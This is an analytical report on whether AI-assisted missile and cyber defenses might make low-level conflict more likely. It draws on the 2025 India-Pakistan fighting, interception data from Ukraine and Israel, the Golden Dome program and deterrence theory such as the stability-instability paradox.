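# Would AI defenses against catastrophic attack encourage more low-level conflict?

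## What would it mean for AI defenses to encourage low-level conflict?

An AI defense relies on artificial intelligence for detection, tracking, decision or repair. One example is a network that tracks incoming missiles and assigns an interceptor to each. Another is software that repairs flaws in a power company's computers before an intruder can use them. Governments want such systems mainly to protect against strategic attacks, which would cripple a whole country, such as a nuclear strike or a cyberattack that shuts down its power and finance for weeks. Some analysts worry that a state with less fear of strategic attack may fight more small wars, because that fear helps keep hostile states from fighting them.

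India and Pakistan show how the worry arises. Both countries claim Kashmir and have nuclear weapons. *Stability under Pressure* (Akhtar 2026) cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures of about 190 warheads for India and 170 for Pakistan. On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on May 7 India struck nine sites across the border. Four days of fighting with missiles, drones and artillery followed. Estimates of the dead range from almost 70 to under 200, the upper limit given in Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025). Political scientists usually reserve the word "war" for fighting that kills more than a thousand combatants, so this was a near-war. Clary counts it as only the third serious and deadly fight directly between two nuclear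 states, after the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969 and the Kargil War of 1999.

India's air defenses largely defeated several waves of Pakistani drones in those days, and they seem to have coped with a limited number of short-range ballistic missiles. In August 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced Mission Sudarshan Chakra, which PMIndia, the prime minister's website, describes as a nationwide security shield due by 2035. *India touts new ballistic missile defense prowess after tests* (Pasricha, 2026) reports three flight tests on June 10 and 11, 2026, after which the defense ministry announced that India could engage missiles of up to intercontinental range. The ministry did not give the range of the targets it hit.

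CISS, a Pakistani think tank, argues that the air defense system described in a new Indian doctrine would make Indian leaders readier to use force against Pakistan, because they would feel surer of protecting critical assets from retaliation. It says the doctrine, released in May 2026, would link tracking systems to weapons in a "kill-web" and shorten the time for decisions, which is the sort of work AI is used for in air defense. This is a partisan source's prediction, and there is no evidence yet that any Indian leader reasons this way, but the mechanism it describes is general.

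### Deterrence and mutual vulnerability

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the act look like a bad bargain. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in treating it as a combination of threats and assurances: the opponent must believe that it will suffer if it acts, and also that it will be left alone if it does not. The reference article *Deterrence theory* gives the usual arithmetic. An attack is deterred when

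chance that the defender retaliates × cost of the retaliation > chance that the attack succeeds × gain from success

Deterrence by punishment changes the left side by threatening retaliation, while deterrence by denial changes the right side by making the attack unlikely to succeed.

Missile interceptors are a standard instrument of denial, but they have a second effect, and most of the debate is about it. An Indian missile shield lowers the chance that a Pakistani missile strike succeeds, so Pakistan has less reason to attack. The same shield also reduces the damage India would expect from Pakistani retaliation, so India has less reason to hold back from an air raid on Pakistan. Which effect is larger depends on the states, the dispute, and which state was closer to acting in the first place. *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) was an early attempt to combine the two ideas in its title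 into one theory, because strategists had tended to treat them separately.

Between nuclear rivals, the left side of the inequality is normally enormous because each can devastate the other even after being struck first, which strategists call mutual vulnerability. It depends on a secure second strike, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could still reach their targets, such as missiles on submarines or moving trucks. When both sides have such weapons, there is little first-strike incentive, which is the advantage a state expects from launching its strategic weapons before its opponent does.

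Even an imperfect defense can disturb deterrence. If a state could destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground, it would need to intercept only the few that remained, and a defense that would fail against a full salvo might manage that. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence could make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and that the mere impression of this ability might undermine deterrence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes the related point that defenses could change an adversary's calculations even without a full guarantee of protection, as long as a first strike would probably fail.

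The rival can respond with new weapons. Pakistan is developing the Ababeel, a missile with several independently targeted warheads, which Akhtar presents as a way to keep India from being confident in its missile defense. Pakistan is also working on a submarine-launched cruise missile. If these programs succeed, India in 2035 might have a working missile defense and still be about as vulnerable as it is today.

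### From intrusion to strategic attack

Low-level conflict covers organized hostile acts short of major war, such as raids, border clashes, limited air strikes, proxy attacks and cyber intrusions. Escalation is movement from such acts toward larger ones, and it is usually pictured as a ladder. The best-known version, in a 1965 book by the American strategist Herman Kahn, has forty-four rungs. In its review, the Harvard Crimson (1965) described a climb from an "ostensible crisis," in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to a "spasm war," in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. A shorter ladder is enough here, rising from cyber intrusions and proxy attacks to border clashes, limited air strikes, major war and finally strategic attack.

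Kahn thought that the high rungs of the escalation ladder influence events well below the point of violence. They "often cast a long shadow before them," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*. The simplest form of the hypothesis is that, if he was right, a defense that makes the top of the ladder less terrible should change behavior at the bottom.

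Akhtar argues that in the 2025 India-Pakistan crisis, nuclear deterrence prevented a general war, as it was designed to, but left room for limited strikes, drone warfare and cyber operations. This is close to the stability–instability paradox, the claim that safely deterring strategic war makes lower-level conflict more likely. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* uses the paradox, among other concepts, to explain the same events.

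States also escalate without fully intending to. On the night of May 7, 2025, Pakistan appears to have launched drones and missiles at several places in India, though its military spokesmen denied it. India struck Pakistani air defense radars the next morning and called this a response in the same domain and with the same intensity. The Pakistani public had heard no admission of the first attack, so India's strikes looked to them like fresh aggression. By May 9, American officials were so worried that Vice President J.D. Vance called Modi to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation.

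### Two factors, and the order in which they move

The catastrophic downside of a conflict is the loss a state expects from escalation to strategic attack, calculated as the probability of that escalation multiplied by the damage it would cause. If a border crisis has a 1 in 500 chance of ending in a nuclear exchange that would kill five million people, its catastrophic downside is 10,000 expected deaths. Those figures are invented, but they show why a four-day conflict with under 200 dead can frighten governments on the other side of the world. Pervaiz (2026) estimates in *One Year After Pahalgam* that the Indian and Pakistani arsenals put nearly 1.7 billion people at risk.

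If a defense halves the deaths from a strategic attack, it also halves the expected deaths, as long as the probability of an attack stays the same. But that probability may change, because it depends partly on the decisions of leaders who know about the defense.

AI defenses could encourage low-level conflict for several reasons. The protected state may push harder in a crisis (analysts call this emboldenment), or its rival may fear a disarming strike and prepare to fire early. The habits that have ended past crises may also weaken. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), from the British think tank BASIC, attributes earlier de-escalation between the two countries to "mutual confidence" that neither would force the other into humiliating defeat or go nuclear, and finds that this confidence rested on a shared fear of nuclear war. A shield on one side reduces that shared fear.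 Cohn, in an older Stimson essay, concluded that Indian missile defense would make escalation harder to control. AI may add another problem. Lonergan notes that an automated response can be too fast to halt, which makes it difficult to assure an opponent that restraint will be rewarded.

The probability could also fall, because an attack that will probably fail is less worth launching, and a government whose cities are intact has less to avenge and more time to think. The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is consistent with either effect. After the first day, Pakistan did almost no observable damage to Indian military sites. This may have helped India keep its strikes measured, but it may equally have made it easier for India to continue them.

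### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who say that defenses "encourage conflict" may mean that small conflicts become more frequent, that each becomes larger, that each is more likely to escalate, or that overall expected harm rises. Expected harm depends on the other three.

expected harm = number of small conflicts × (direct harm in each + chance of escalation × damage from strategic attack)

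A defense can push these terms in different directions at once. The table continues the invented example over twenty years.

| | No shield | Shield, same chance of escalation | Shield, higher chance of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small conflicts | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Direct deaths in each | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Chance that each escalates to strategic attack | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 300 |
| Deaths in a strategic attack | 5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
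| Expected deaths in total | 40,800 | 31,800 | 51,800 |

In the middle column, there is more fighting and it is deadlier, as critics of the shield predict, yet expected deaths fall by about a fifth. In the last column, the only further change is a different chance of escalation, and this eliminates the reduction. Direct deaths from the small conflicts rise from 800 to 1,800 but are a small part of either total, so whether the shield reduces total harm depends mostly on the chance of escalation, which nobody has measured.

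The formula leaves out strategic attacks that don't grow out of a small conflict, such as a surprise attack or one triggered by a false alarm, and a shield might help or hurt there too. It also adds up nearly certain deaths and very unlikely ones as if they were equivalent. In the example, the thousand extra deaths would almost surely happen, while the people counted as saved would most likely have survived without the shield. A planner may accept that exchange, but people who live beside the border might not.

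### Who is protected

The 2025 fighting shows that the people protected by missile defenses may not be the ones under fire. According to the Stimson Center, firing near the Line of Control that divides Kashmir killed more than 50 people, plausibly the majority of the dead. Interceptors that guard Delhi against ballistic missiles can't protect villages near the line from mortar fire.

There are three cases between states. In the first, only one side is protected, so it has less to lose from escalation while its rival has as much to lose as before. Pakistani analysts fear this case, and it is the one where emboldenment is easiest to imagine.

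When both sides have defenses, each is safer from the other's retaliation but less able to threaten its own. Something like this already exists in South Asia at lower levels of conflict. There is no evidence that any manned aircraft crossed into the other side's airspace during the four days of fighting, which Clary reads as a sign of how seriously each side took the other's air defenses. Both sides used standoff missiles and drones instead. Defenses on both sides changed the form of the fighting, but it is hard to say whether they changed the amount.

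The remaining case is protection that affects a third party, such as an ally. A state behind a shield may promise more readily to defend a friend, because keeping the promise would be less dangerous, and the friend may then take more risks. In September 2025 Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed a defense pact that treats aggression against one as aggression against both. Outsiders quickly speculated that the pact extended a nuclear umbrella, though Akhtar insists it does not. A third party can also be a rival. India wants missile defense partly because of China's arsenal, and Pakistan has to plan against whatever India builds.

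### A claim that evidence could count against

In testable form, the hypothesis is that when a state's leaders come to believe a defense will greatly reduce the damage their state would suffer from strategic attack, low-level conflicts between that state and its rivals become more frequent or more severe than they otherwise would. This covers the first two of the four outcomes. The other two, more escalation and more total harm, are separate claims that need their own evidence.

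If the hypothesis is true, low-level conflict should increase after leaders gain confidence in the defense, and the protected side should start more of it. The effect should be strongest in disputes where fear of escalation was the main restraint, and it should fade if the rival restores its ability to retaliate. It would count against the hypothesis if protected states behaved no differently from similar states without protection, if the unprotected side accounted for the extra fighting, or if records of leaders' deliberations showed that money, trade or public opinion had held them back all along and nuclear fear had mattered little.

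States often buy defenses after they have been attacked, so conflict may already be rising before a defense is in place. India retaliated for attacks in Kashmir in 2016 and 2019, and more heavily in 2025. On May 12, 2025, three months before he announced the shield, Modi declared that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail." An analyst who looked only at the years after 2035 and found more Indian strikes could mistake the continuation of an old trend for an effect of the interceptors. Herald Goa's *PM Modi Unveils 'Sudarshan Chakra'* reports that the project will also include precision counterstrikes and protection against hacking, so any later change in Indian behavior might come from the new means of attack.

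A quiet border would also be hard to interpret. If Indian leaders never trusted the shield to protect their cities, their restraint wouldn't show how leaders behave when they do trust one. They might instead trust a shield that would fail, and CISS considers this "false confidence" the greater danger. Because leaders act on what they believe about a defense, a test has to measure that belief separately from the number of missiles the defense can stop.

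## How much damage can AI-assisted defenses prevent today?

As of late 2026, air defenses stop most attack drones and, until interceptors run out, most ballistic missiles with conventional warheads. No country can stop a large nuclear attack. In software, AI finds flaws far faster than people fix them. Today's working defenses therefore mostly reduce the damage from conventional war and low-level conflict, while the hypothesis is about states that feel safer from strategic attack.

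### How an interception works

To stop a warhead, a missile defense has to detect the launch, track the missile to predict its path, distinguish the warhead from objects flying alongside it, assign an interceptor, and hit the target. It can attempt the interception in the boost phase, while the missile's engine is still burning; in midcourse, while the warhead coasts through space; or in the final moments, as the warhead falls.

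AI should help most with tracking targets and assigning weapons to them, because these are calculations that must be done quickly. In a raid of several hundred drones and missiles, software can combine reports from many radars and match each target to the cheapest weapon that can reach it, faster than a crew could. The United States wants this for Golden Dome, the national missile defense that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. Senior military leaders see a key role for AI in its command system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026). The program's first large tests concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, as DefenseScoop reported in *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

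Discrimination means telling warheads from decoys, and software can do it only if some sensor picks up a difference between them. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a decoy balloon can travel beside a heavy warhead throughout midcourse. The physicists Lamb and Grego, in *Golden Dome* (2025), call discrimination an unsolved problem and think the Pentagon has made little progress on it. In Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026), two MIT researchers argue that decoys make midcourse interception highly unlikely wherever the interceptors are based.

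Hitting a missile in its boost phase avoids the decoys, because the missile has not released them yet. Lamb and Grego estimate that an interceptor has roughly 100 to 200 seconds after launch to reach an intercontinental missile. Faster decisions would help most in this phase, and an AI that could confirm a real attack within a few seconds would save a useful part of that time. But the time available would still be limited by how long the missile burns. Solid-fuel missiles typically burn for about 170 seconds, and the physics abstract *The "Golden Dome"* notes that they could reach American cities without burning for the full time.

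### Why small raids are easier to stop

Defenders make up for misses by firing more than once. *How Did Israel's Missile Defense Perform in the "12-Day War"?* puts the chance that a single Israeli Arrow interceptor hits at 80 to 90 percent, and the chance that at least one of two hits at over 96 percent. In general, if each interceptor hits with probability *p* and the defender fires *k* of them at every warhead, then

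warheads that get through = number of warheads × (1 − *p*)^*k*

But *k* shrinks as the raid grows. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a Substack post by pimpale, gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting. Against 10 warheads, 44 interceptors allow four shots at each and a fifth at four of them. In a raid of 500 warheads, most would not be shot at. The table applies the formula to both raids, then varies the interceptors' accuracy and number.

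| Interceptors | Chance that each hits | Get through, of 10 warheads | Get through, of 500 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 55% | 0.3 | 476 |
| 44 | 90% | fewer than 0.001 | 460 |
| 2,200 | 55% | practically none | 16 |
| 2,200 | 90% | practically none | 0.03 |

AI guidance might make interceptors more accurate, which would greatly improve the defense against 10 warheads but do almost nothing against 500. With fifty times as many interceptors at today's accuracy, 16 of the 500 warheads would still get through, which is a strategic attack. Stopping all 500 would require large improvements in both accuracy and the number of interceptors.

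These figures overstate how well the defense would work, because they treat every shot as independent and assume that the defender knows which objects are warheads. If each of the 10 warheads travels with nine decoys that no sensor can tell apart from it, the defender has 44 interceptors for 100 objects, and on average about 7.6 warheads get through. Even with 90 percent accuracy, about 6 would get through. If one interceptor mistakes a decoy for a warhead, the next probably will too, so firing again doesn't help much.

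Even "small" nuclear attacks may not be small in this sense. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, list some plausible small attacks. Russia or China might launch a limited strike to coerce the United States, using a dozen missiles with 60 warheads in total, and a single Russian submarine acting without authority could launch 16 missiles with about 100. If 44 interceptors each had a 55 percent chance of stopping a warhead and the attacker used no decoys, about 36 of the 60 warheads would arrive in the first case and about 76 of the 100 in the second.

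### Interception rates in Ukraine

Ukraine currently has the largest record of air defense under attack. In October 2026 its forces shot down 4,455 propeller-driven attack drones and decoys, 2,688 jet-powered attack drones and 11 ballistic missiles, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). The article doesn't include how many of each type Russia launched, so interception rates have to come from other sources.

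Ukraine stops 95 to 100 percent of Russia's propeller drones, depending on the weather, according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, as reported by Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. Russia began launching faster jet drones in large numbers in late summer, and Ukraine stopped only about 55 percent of the 2,730 it faced in September. By December 6, Drapatyi said the rate for jet drones was at least 80 percent. The General Staff reported slightly lower rates for one week in late November, 77 percent for jet drones and 91 percent for other drones, according to Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

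None of these rates separates the contribution of AI from that of radars, pilots and ammunition. F-16 fighters account for 40 percent of the jet drones shot down, which suggests that much of the improvement may have come from pilots and missiles.

Damage can also grow while the interception rate is high, because it depends on how many weapons get through. An attacker can raise that number by launching more, even as the defender's percentage improves. In that November week, 255 jet drones got through. Russia was launching far more, and civilian deaths in October were 95 percent higher than a year earlier. Fenbert describes 2026 as the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians since the first year of the full-scale invasion.

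In June, Ukraine stopped 89 percent of all drones and missiles but only 40 percent of the ballistic missiles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine*. From September through November, it stopped about 8 percent of ballistic missiles, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), which compares 26 recorded interceptions with a research group's estimate of 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles launched. The Air Force has not published the number of launches, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, but counting errors are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

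The explanation is a shortage of interceptors. Only the American Patriot system reliably stops ballistic missiles in Ukraine, and the Pentagon was holding back about 60 Patriot interceptors, some of which European countries had already paid for. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that empty launchers let nearly every Russian ballistic missile reach its target. ACLED, which tracks armed conflicts, also reports that Kyiv's defenders stop almost all cruise missiles but lack the Patriots to deal with ballistic ones. Better tracking or assignment could not have made up for the shortage.

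### Rates, stocks and prices in the Iran war

Israel had many more interceptors, as well as American ones. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Iran fired about 650 ballistic missiles at Israel over forty days. The Israeli military said that around 92 percent of the first 400 were intercepted, according to AFP's *Iran has fired 400 missiles at Israel, 92% intercepted* (2026). Breaking Defense cites a rate of almost 90 percent for the whole period. Al-Quds, a Palestinian newspaper, reported leaked Israeli data showing that 77 missiles got through, 61 of them with cluster warheads that scattered small bombs over more than 380 sites. That implies an interception rate of 88 percent, close to the published figure. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, the rate was 86 percent, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced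 Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion*, which also claims that Israel's defenses stopped over 99 percent of Iranian drones.

To do this, Israel and the United States used interceptors that they cannot replace quickly. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in July that the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its prewar inventory, as Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. THAAD interceptors, which hit ballistic missiles at higher altitude, had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278. Breaking Defense estimates that defending Israel used up a larger share of the available American interceptors than of Iran's medium-range missiles. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, expects that the shortage may force commanders to take more risks with each interception,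 and says there are no good alternatives to the two systems.

The Army has asked for 857 THAAD interceptors in its 2027 budget. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that deliveries won't start until mid-2029 and that by the end of that year they will have replaced the interceptors used in the war.

Price explains much of the difference between drones and missiles. The newsletter Broad Horizon estimates that an attack drone costs $20,000 to $50,000 and that Ukraine's small interceptor drones cost $1,000 to $2,500. It credits those interceptors with over 70 percent of the kills of Shaheds, the Iranian-designed drones that Russia uses. Against drones, the defender can spend less than the attacker. Broad Horizon estimates that a ballistic missile costs $1 million to $3 million. A Patriot interceptor can cost around $4 million, according to Space War, and a THAAD interceptor roughly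 $12.7 million, according to Egypt Independent. Firing two THAAD interceptors at one missile would cost about $25 million, at least eight times the missile's price.

A rich defender may still find that worthwhile if the missile would otherwise hit an apartment block, but the comparison shows which side would run out first in a long war.

Israel's interception rate is a poor guide to how well defenses would work against a nuclear attack. An intercontinental missile travels at about 15,000 miles per hour, and Lamb and Grego note that its warhead can be up to a million times more powerful than the conventional ones Israel faced. If the 77 missiles that got through had carried nuclear warheads, Israel would have been left in ruins despite intercepting 88 percent. Interest in a national shield grew after Israel's defense against Iranian missiles in April and October 2024, and *Can the Iron Dome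 Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025) examines whether that success would transfer. In Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?*, Wright says that interceptors can now "hit a bullet with a bullet" a high percentage of the time under good circumstances, but he thinks Israel's results are unlikely to carry over to Golden Dome.

### Golden Dome's two stages

Trump ordered a defense against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome program, described a narrower plan on September 17, 2026. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing weapons and sensors. It would prioritize defending against a surprise strike on U.S. leaders (a "decapitation" attack) and an attack by a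 "rogue" state such as North Korea. The second stage, due by 2035, would add new technology, including better sensing, better communications, and directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

The first stage is therefore largely software work, aimed at small raids where the numbers favor the defender. But it starts from very little. When Guetlein was asked at a congressional hearing how many American cities Patriot or THAAD batteries protected, he answered, "Today, none," according to The Cipher Brief.

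Guetlein said in March that the program would cost $185 billion over 10 years, or $18.5 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May that a system able to carry out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $60 billion a year. Much of the gap probably comes from a difference in scope, since Guetlein's figure is for the Pentagon's own design. He says that outside estimators misunderstand that design, but the Pentagon has refused the budget office's requests for briefings on it, so outsiders can't check his figure.

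Golden Dome's funding and hardware are both uncertain. Congress provided $5.6 billion in 2025 for space-based interceptors, satellites that would ram missiles during their boost phase. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in August 2026, and flight tests begin in 2027. Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated in September that a further $18 billion for Golden Dome was unlikely to pass. Guetlein has said the program will not produce the space interceptors if they are not "affordable and scalable."

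### Could AI make interceptors cheap enough?

Lamb and Grego see no prospect in the foreseeable future of defending against a major Russian or Chinese missile attack. A defense would have to destroy hundreds or thousands of missiles or warheads mixed with decoys, and Russia and China would design new weapons to get around it. Lamb and Grego are also pessimistic about the smaller goals of the first stage. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over seven decades, they write, without demonstrating that any system can stop even one warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. They expect that for the next 15 years the existing ground-based system will not be reliable against more than a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Lamb chaired the American Physical Society's 2025 study of missile defense, and Grego co-chaired it. Grego also works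 for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes Golden Dome, but the numbers are calculated from burn times and orbits.

An interceptor in orbit passes over any launch site only briefly, so when a missile launches, almost all of the interceptors are too far away to hit it. The physicists' study found that to stop four liquid-fuel missiles launched together from North Korea, the United States would need at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, firing automatically without checking that the threat was real. For ten solid-fuel missiles, which burn out sooner, it would need about 40,000, and building and launching them could cost about $1 trillion.

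Advocates disagree about what is within reach. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls a layered defense with space-based interceptors "achievable today." In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) consider the size of the constellation separately for each adversary. That seems right, since a constellation large enough to defend against North Korea may not be enough against Russia.

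The most optimistic writer about AI is pimpale, who agrees that current defenses are "grossly inadequate" but expects AI to automate most of the design, integration and production work by the mid-2030s. Unit costs would then fall by orders of magnitude, and a superpower could afford thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space.

By the physicists' figures, 40,000 interceptors would cost a trillion dollars, or $25 million each, so 100,000 would cost $2.5 trillion. If the price fell tenfold, 100,000 would cost $250 billion, which a superpower could pay over a decade. But if the number of missiles stopped grew in proportion to the number of interceptors, 100,000 interceptors could stop only about 25 solid-fuel missiles launched together. That is far short of a full Russian attack, though it could be enough for pimpale's purpose of catching the few missiles that survive a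 disarming first strike. The physicists and the optimist are therefore mostly answering different questions, and even the optimistic forecast describes a shield useful mainly to the side that strikes first.

How quickly defenses could improve depends more on factories and flight tests than on software. AI is ahead of the schedule in pimpale's post, which predicted that systems would complete multi-day tasks by themselves in the early 2030s. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that public models could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But pimpale also acknowledges that once design is fast, physical experiments limit the speed of progress. The rival's engineers would have AI too, and could use it to build cheaper missiles and better decoys.

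### Software flaws

Cyber defenders have to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, write a repair and get everyone who runs the software to install it. AI has made finding flaws much easier. The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and credits AI with most of the increase, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

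Microsoft can repair its own products, but much of the world's software belongs to small companies or volunteers, and there the later steps are slower. The AI company Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its Glasswing project has found with AI. VulnCheck's critical review of the ledger counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, about 4 percent had a fix. Some of the others may be minor, and maintainers may have made some repairs that the ledger doesn't yet show, but the backlog is large.

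The same skill helps attackers, who need only one unrepaired flaw. VulnCheck found that attackers still exploited about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws in 2026. Because the number of recorded flaws had doubled, the number exploited roughly doubled too. Withholding the skill from a model is difficult. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, but The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the model still scored 81 percent on a hacking test, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor. Moonshot has since released the model for anyone to download.

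Defenders have a head start because the strongest models are not available for download. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind the strongest ones in cyber ability. That is plenty of time for Microsoft to repair a flaw, but it may be too little for a regional power company that runs old control equipment and cannot easily shut it down for an update. None of these counts measures how much damage AI has prevented from a cyberattack on a whole country's power or financial system, and an attacker with that aim would need only a few flaws in the right places.

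### How far defenses blunt each type of attack

| Type of attack | How far defenses can blunt it in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven drones | 91–100% intercepted in Ukraine | Vivdych; Fenbert |
| Jet-powered drones | About 77–80% intercepted in Ukraine, up from 55% in September | Vivdych; Fenbert |
| Conventional ballistic missiles, ample interceptors | Almost 90% intercepted in Israel | Breaking Defense |
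| Conventional ballistic missiles, few interceptors | About 8% intercepted in Ukraine | The New Voice of Ukraine |
| A few long-range nuclear missiles | Possibly, if the decoys are simple; unproven in realistic conditions | Lamb and Grego |
| Major Russian or Chinese nuclear attack | Hardly at all | Lamb and Grego |
| Cyberattack through software flaws | Unmeasured; about 4% of the flaws in Glasswing's ledger marked as fixed | Infosecurity Magazine |

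## Does the stability–instability paradox still hold once defenses work?

The stability–instability paradox holds that safety from strategic war makes small wars more likely. It describes rivals who have no effective shield, and it assumes that neither side could survive a strategic war. A working AI defense would make that assumption false for at least one of them, so the paradox doesn't apply directly, even though a shield also makes strategic war less terrible. A shield may still lead to more small wars, but for nearly the opposite reason.

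### The argument step by step

Glenn Snyder set out the paradox in a 1965 essay about Cold War Europe. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart had already written in 1954 that as the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, it made limited war more possible (quoted in Johnson 2024, *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*).

The argument begins with the claim that strategic war would be suicidal for both sides. The political scientist Robert Jervis defines this fairly precisely in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*. A state can win a war even if it ends up worse off than before, as long as it does better than it would have by giving way. Britain and France won the Second World War in this sense, because a Nazi victory would have been worse than the losses they suffered. Nobody could win an all-out nuclear war even in this sense, because making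 the concessions needed to avoid it would have been less harmful.

Each government also has to know this, and to know that the other knows it. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* quotes Snyder as writing that rivals will be "less inhibited about initiating conventional war" when each is aware that neither has a "full first-strike capability." Such a capability is the ability to destroy so much of a rival's arsenal in one blow that the rival can't do serious damage in return.

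Under these conditions, a threat to start a strategic war over a small stake is no longer believable. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced a policy of massive retaliation, under which it might answer even a conventional Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Once the Soviet Union could devastate the United States in return, carrying out that threat would have been suicidal, and Western strategists worried that Soviet leaders would stop believing it.

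Small fights then look safe, at least to the side that expects to win them. Kurita compares the result to a world in which neither side has nuclear weapons, so the side with the stronger army is free to use it. In the Europe Snyder wrote about, that side was the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

Scholars still disagree about why the Warsaw Pact never invaded Western Europe, and some doubt that the Soviet Union ever wanted to. The best-known recent case, the fighting between India and Pakistan, also fits the theory badly. S. Paul Kapur's *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) argues that the paradox explains American and Soviet violence during the Cold War but not this conflict. Pakistan has the weaker army, and if nuclear war were out of the question, India could answer every raid or proxy attack with a conventional offensive that Pakistan would lose. As Kurita explains Kapur's argument, Pakistan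 can risk such attacks only because a large Indian offensive might lead to nuclear war. Small conflicts in South Asia would then depend on the possibility of nuclear war, whereas Snyder's theory expected them in Europe because nuclear war was unlikely.

### Two readings of the paradox

Johnson separates two explanations of the paradox that writers often conflate. In the "red-line" explanation, which he considers dominant among scholars and policymakers, neither side would ever let a small conflict grow into strategic war, so both can use force for limited aims with negligible risk. In the brinkmanship explanation, which Johnson takes from Christopher Watterson, every small conflict carries some risk of nuclear war that nobody can remove, and states start or prolong such conflicts partly because the shared risk may frighten the other side into concessions.

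Jervis doubted that the ceiling exists, arguing in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that it would hold only if levels of violence were "hermetically sealed off from each other." During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, and Jervis writes that this convinced President Kennedy that the crisis was too dangerous to continue. Kennedy remarked, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word," when another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union.

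On the brinkmanship reading, risk lets a state press its opponent but also makes both sides reluctant to start a conflict. Jervis thought this reluctance was important enough that "too much stability could make the world safe for coercion and violence." Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had made a similar point in 1961. They wrote that if fear of a spiral into total war helps to prevent local wars, agreements that make the spiral less likely may make local wars more likely, and that this might be worth accepting.

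The historical evidence supports Jervis's view that leaders can't fully control a crisis, though it doesn't show how large the remaining risk is. Johnson's evidence is weaker because he relies on fictional scenarios of a war over Taiwan, which he offers as illustrations, not predictions. Even authors who use the paradox today seem to have little confidence that a limited war would stay limited. *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox* (Hiim and Tunsjø 2025) argues that the seas off East Asia are likelier to see a limited war than Europe was to see a land war before 1989, and that such a war might escalate to limited nuclear war.

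### Why a milder catastrophe is not a more stable one

The two readings give different answers about shields. A government that is deciding whether to launch a raid might reason that the raid is worthwhile if

gain from the raid > direct cost of the fighting + chance of strategic attack × damage from strategic attack

The last product is the catastrophic downside. On the red-line reading, it is close to zero even though the damage would be enormous, because neither side would let a strategic attack happen. A shield that halves the damage therefore gives the raider almost no benefit.

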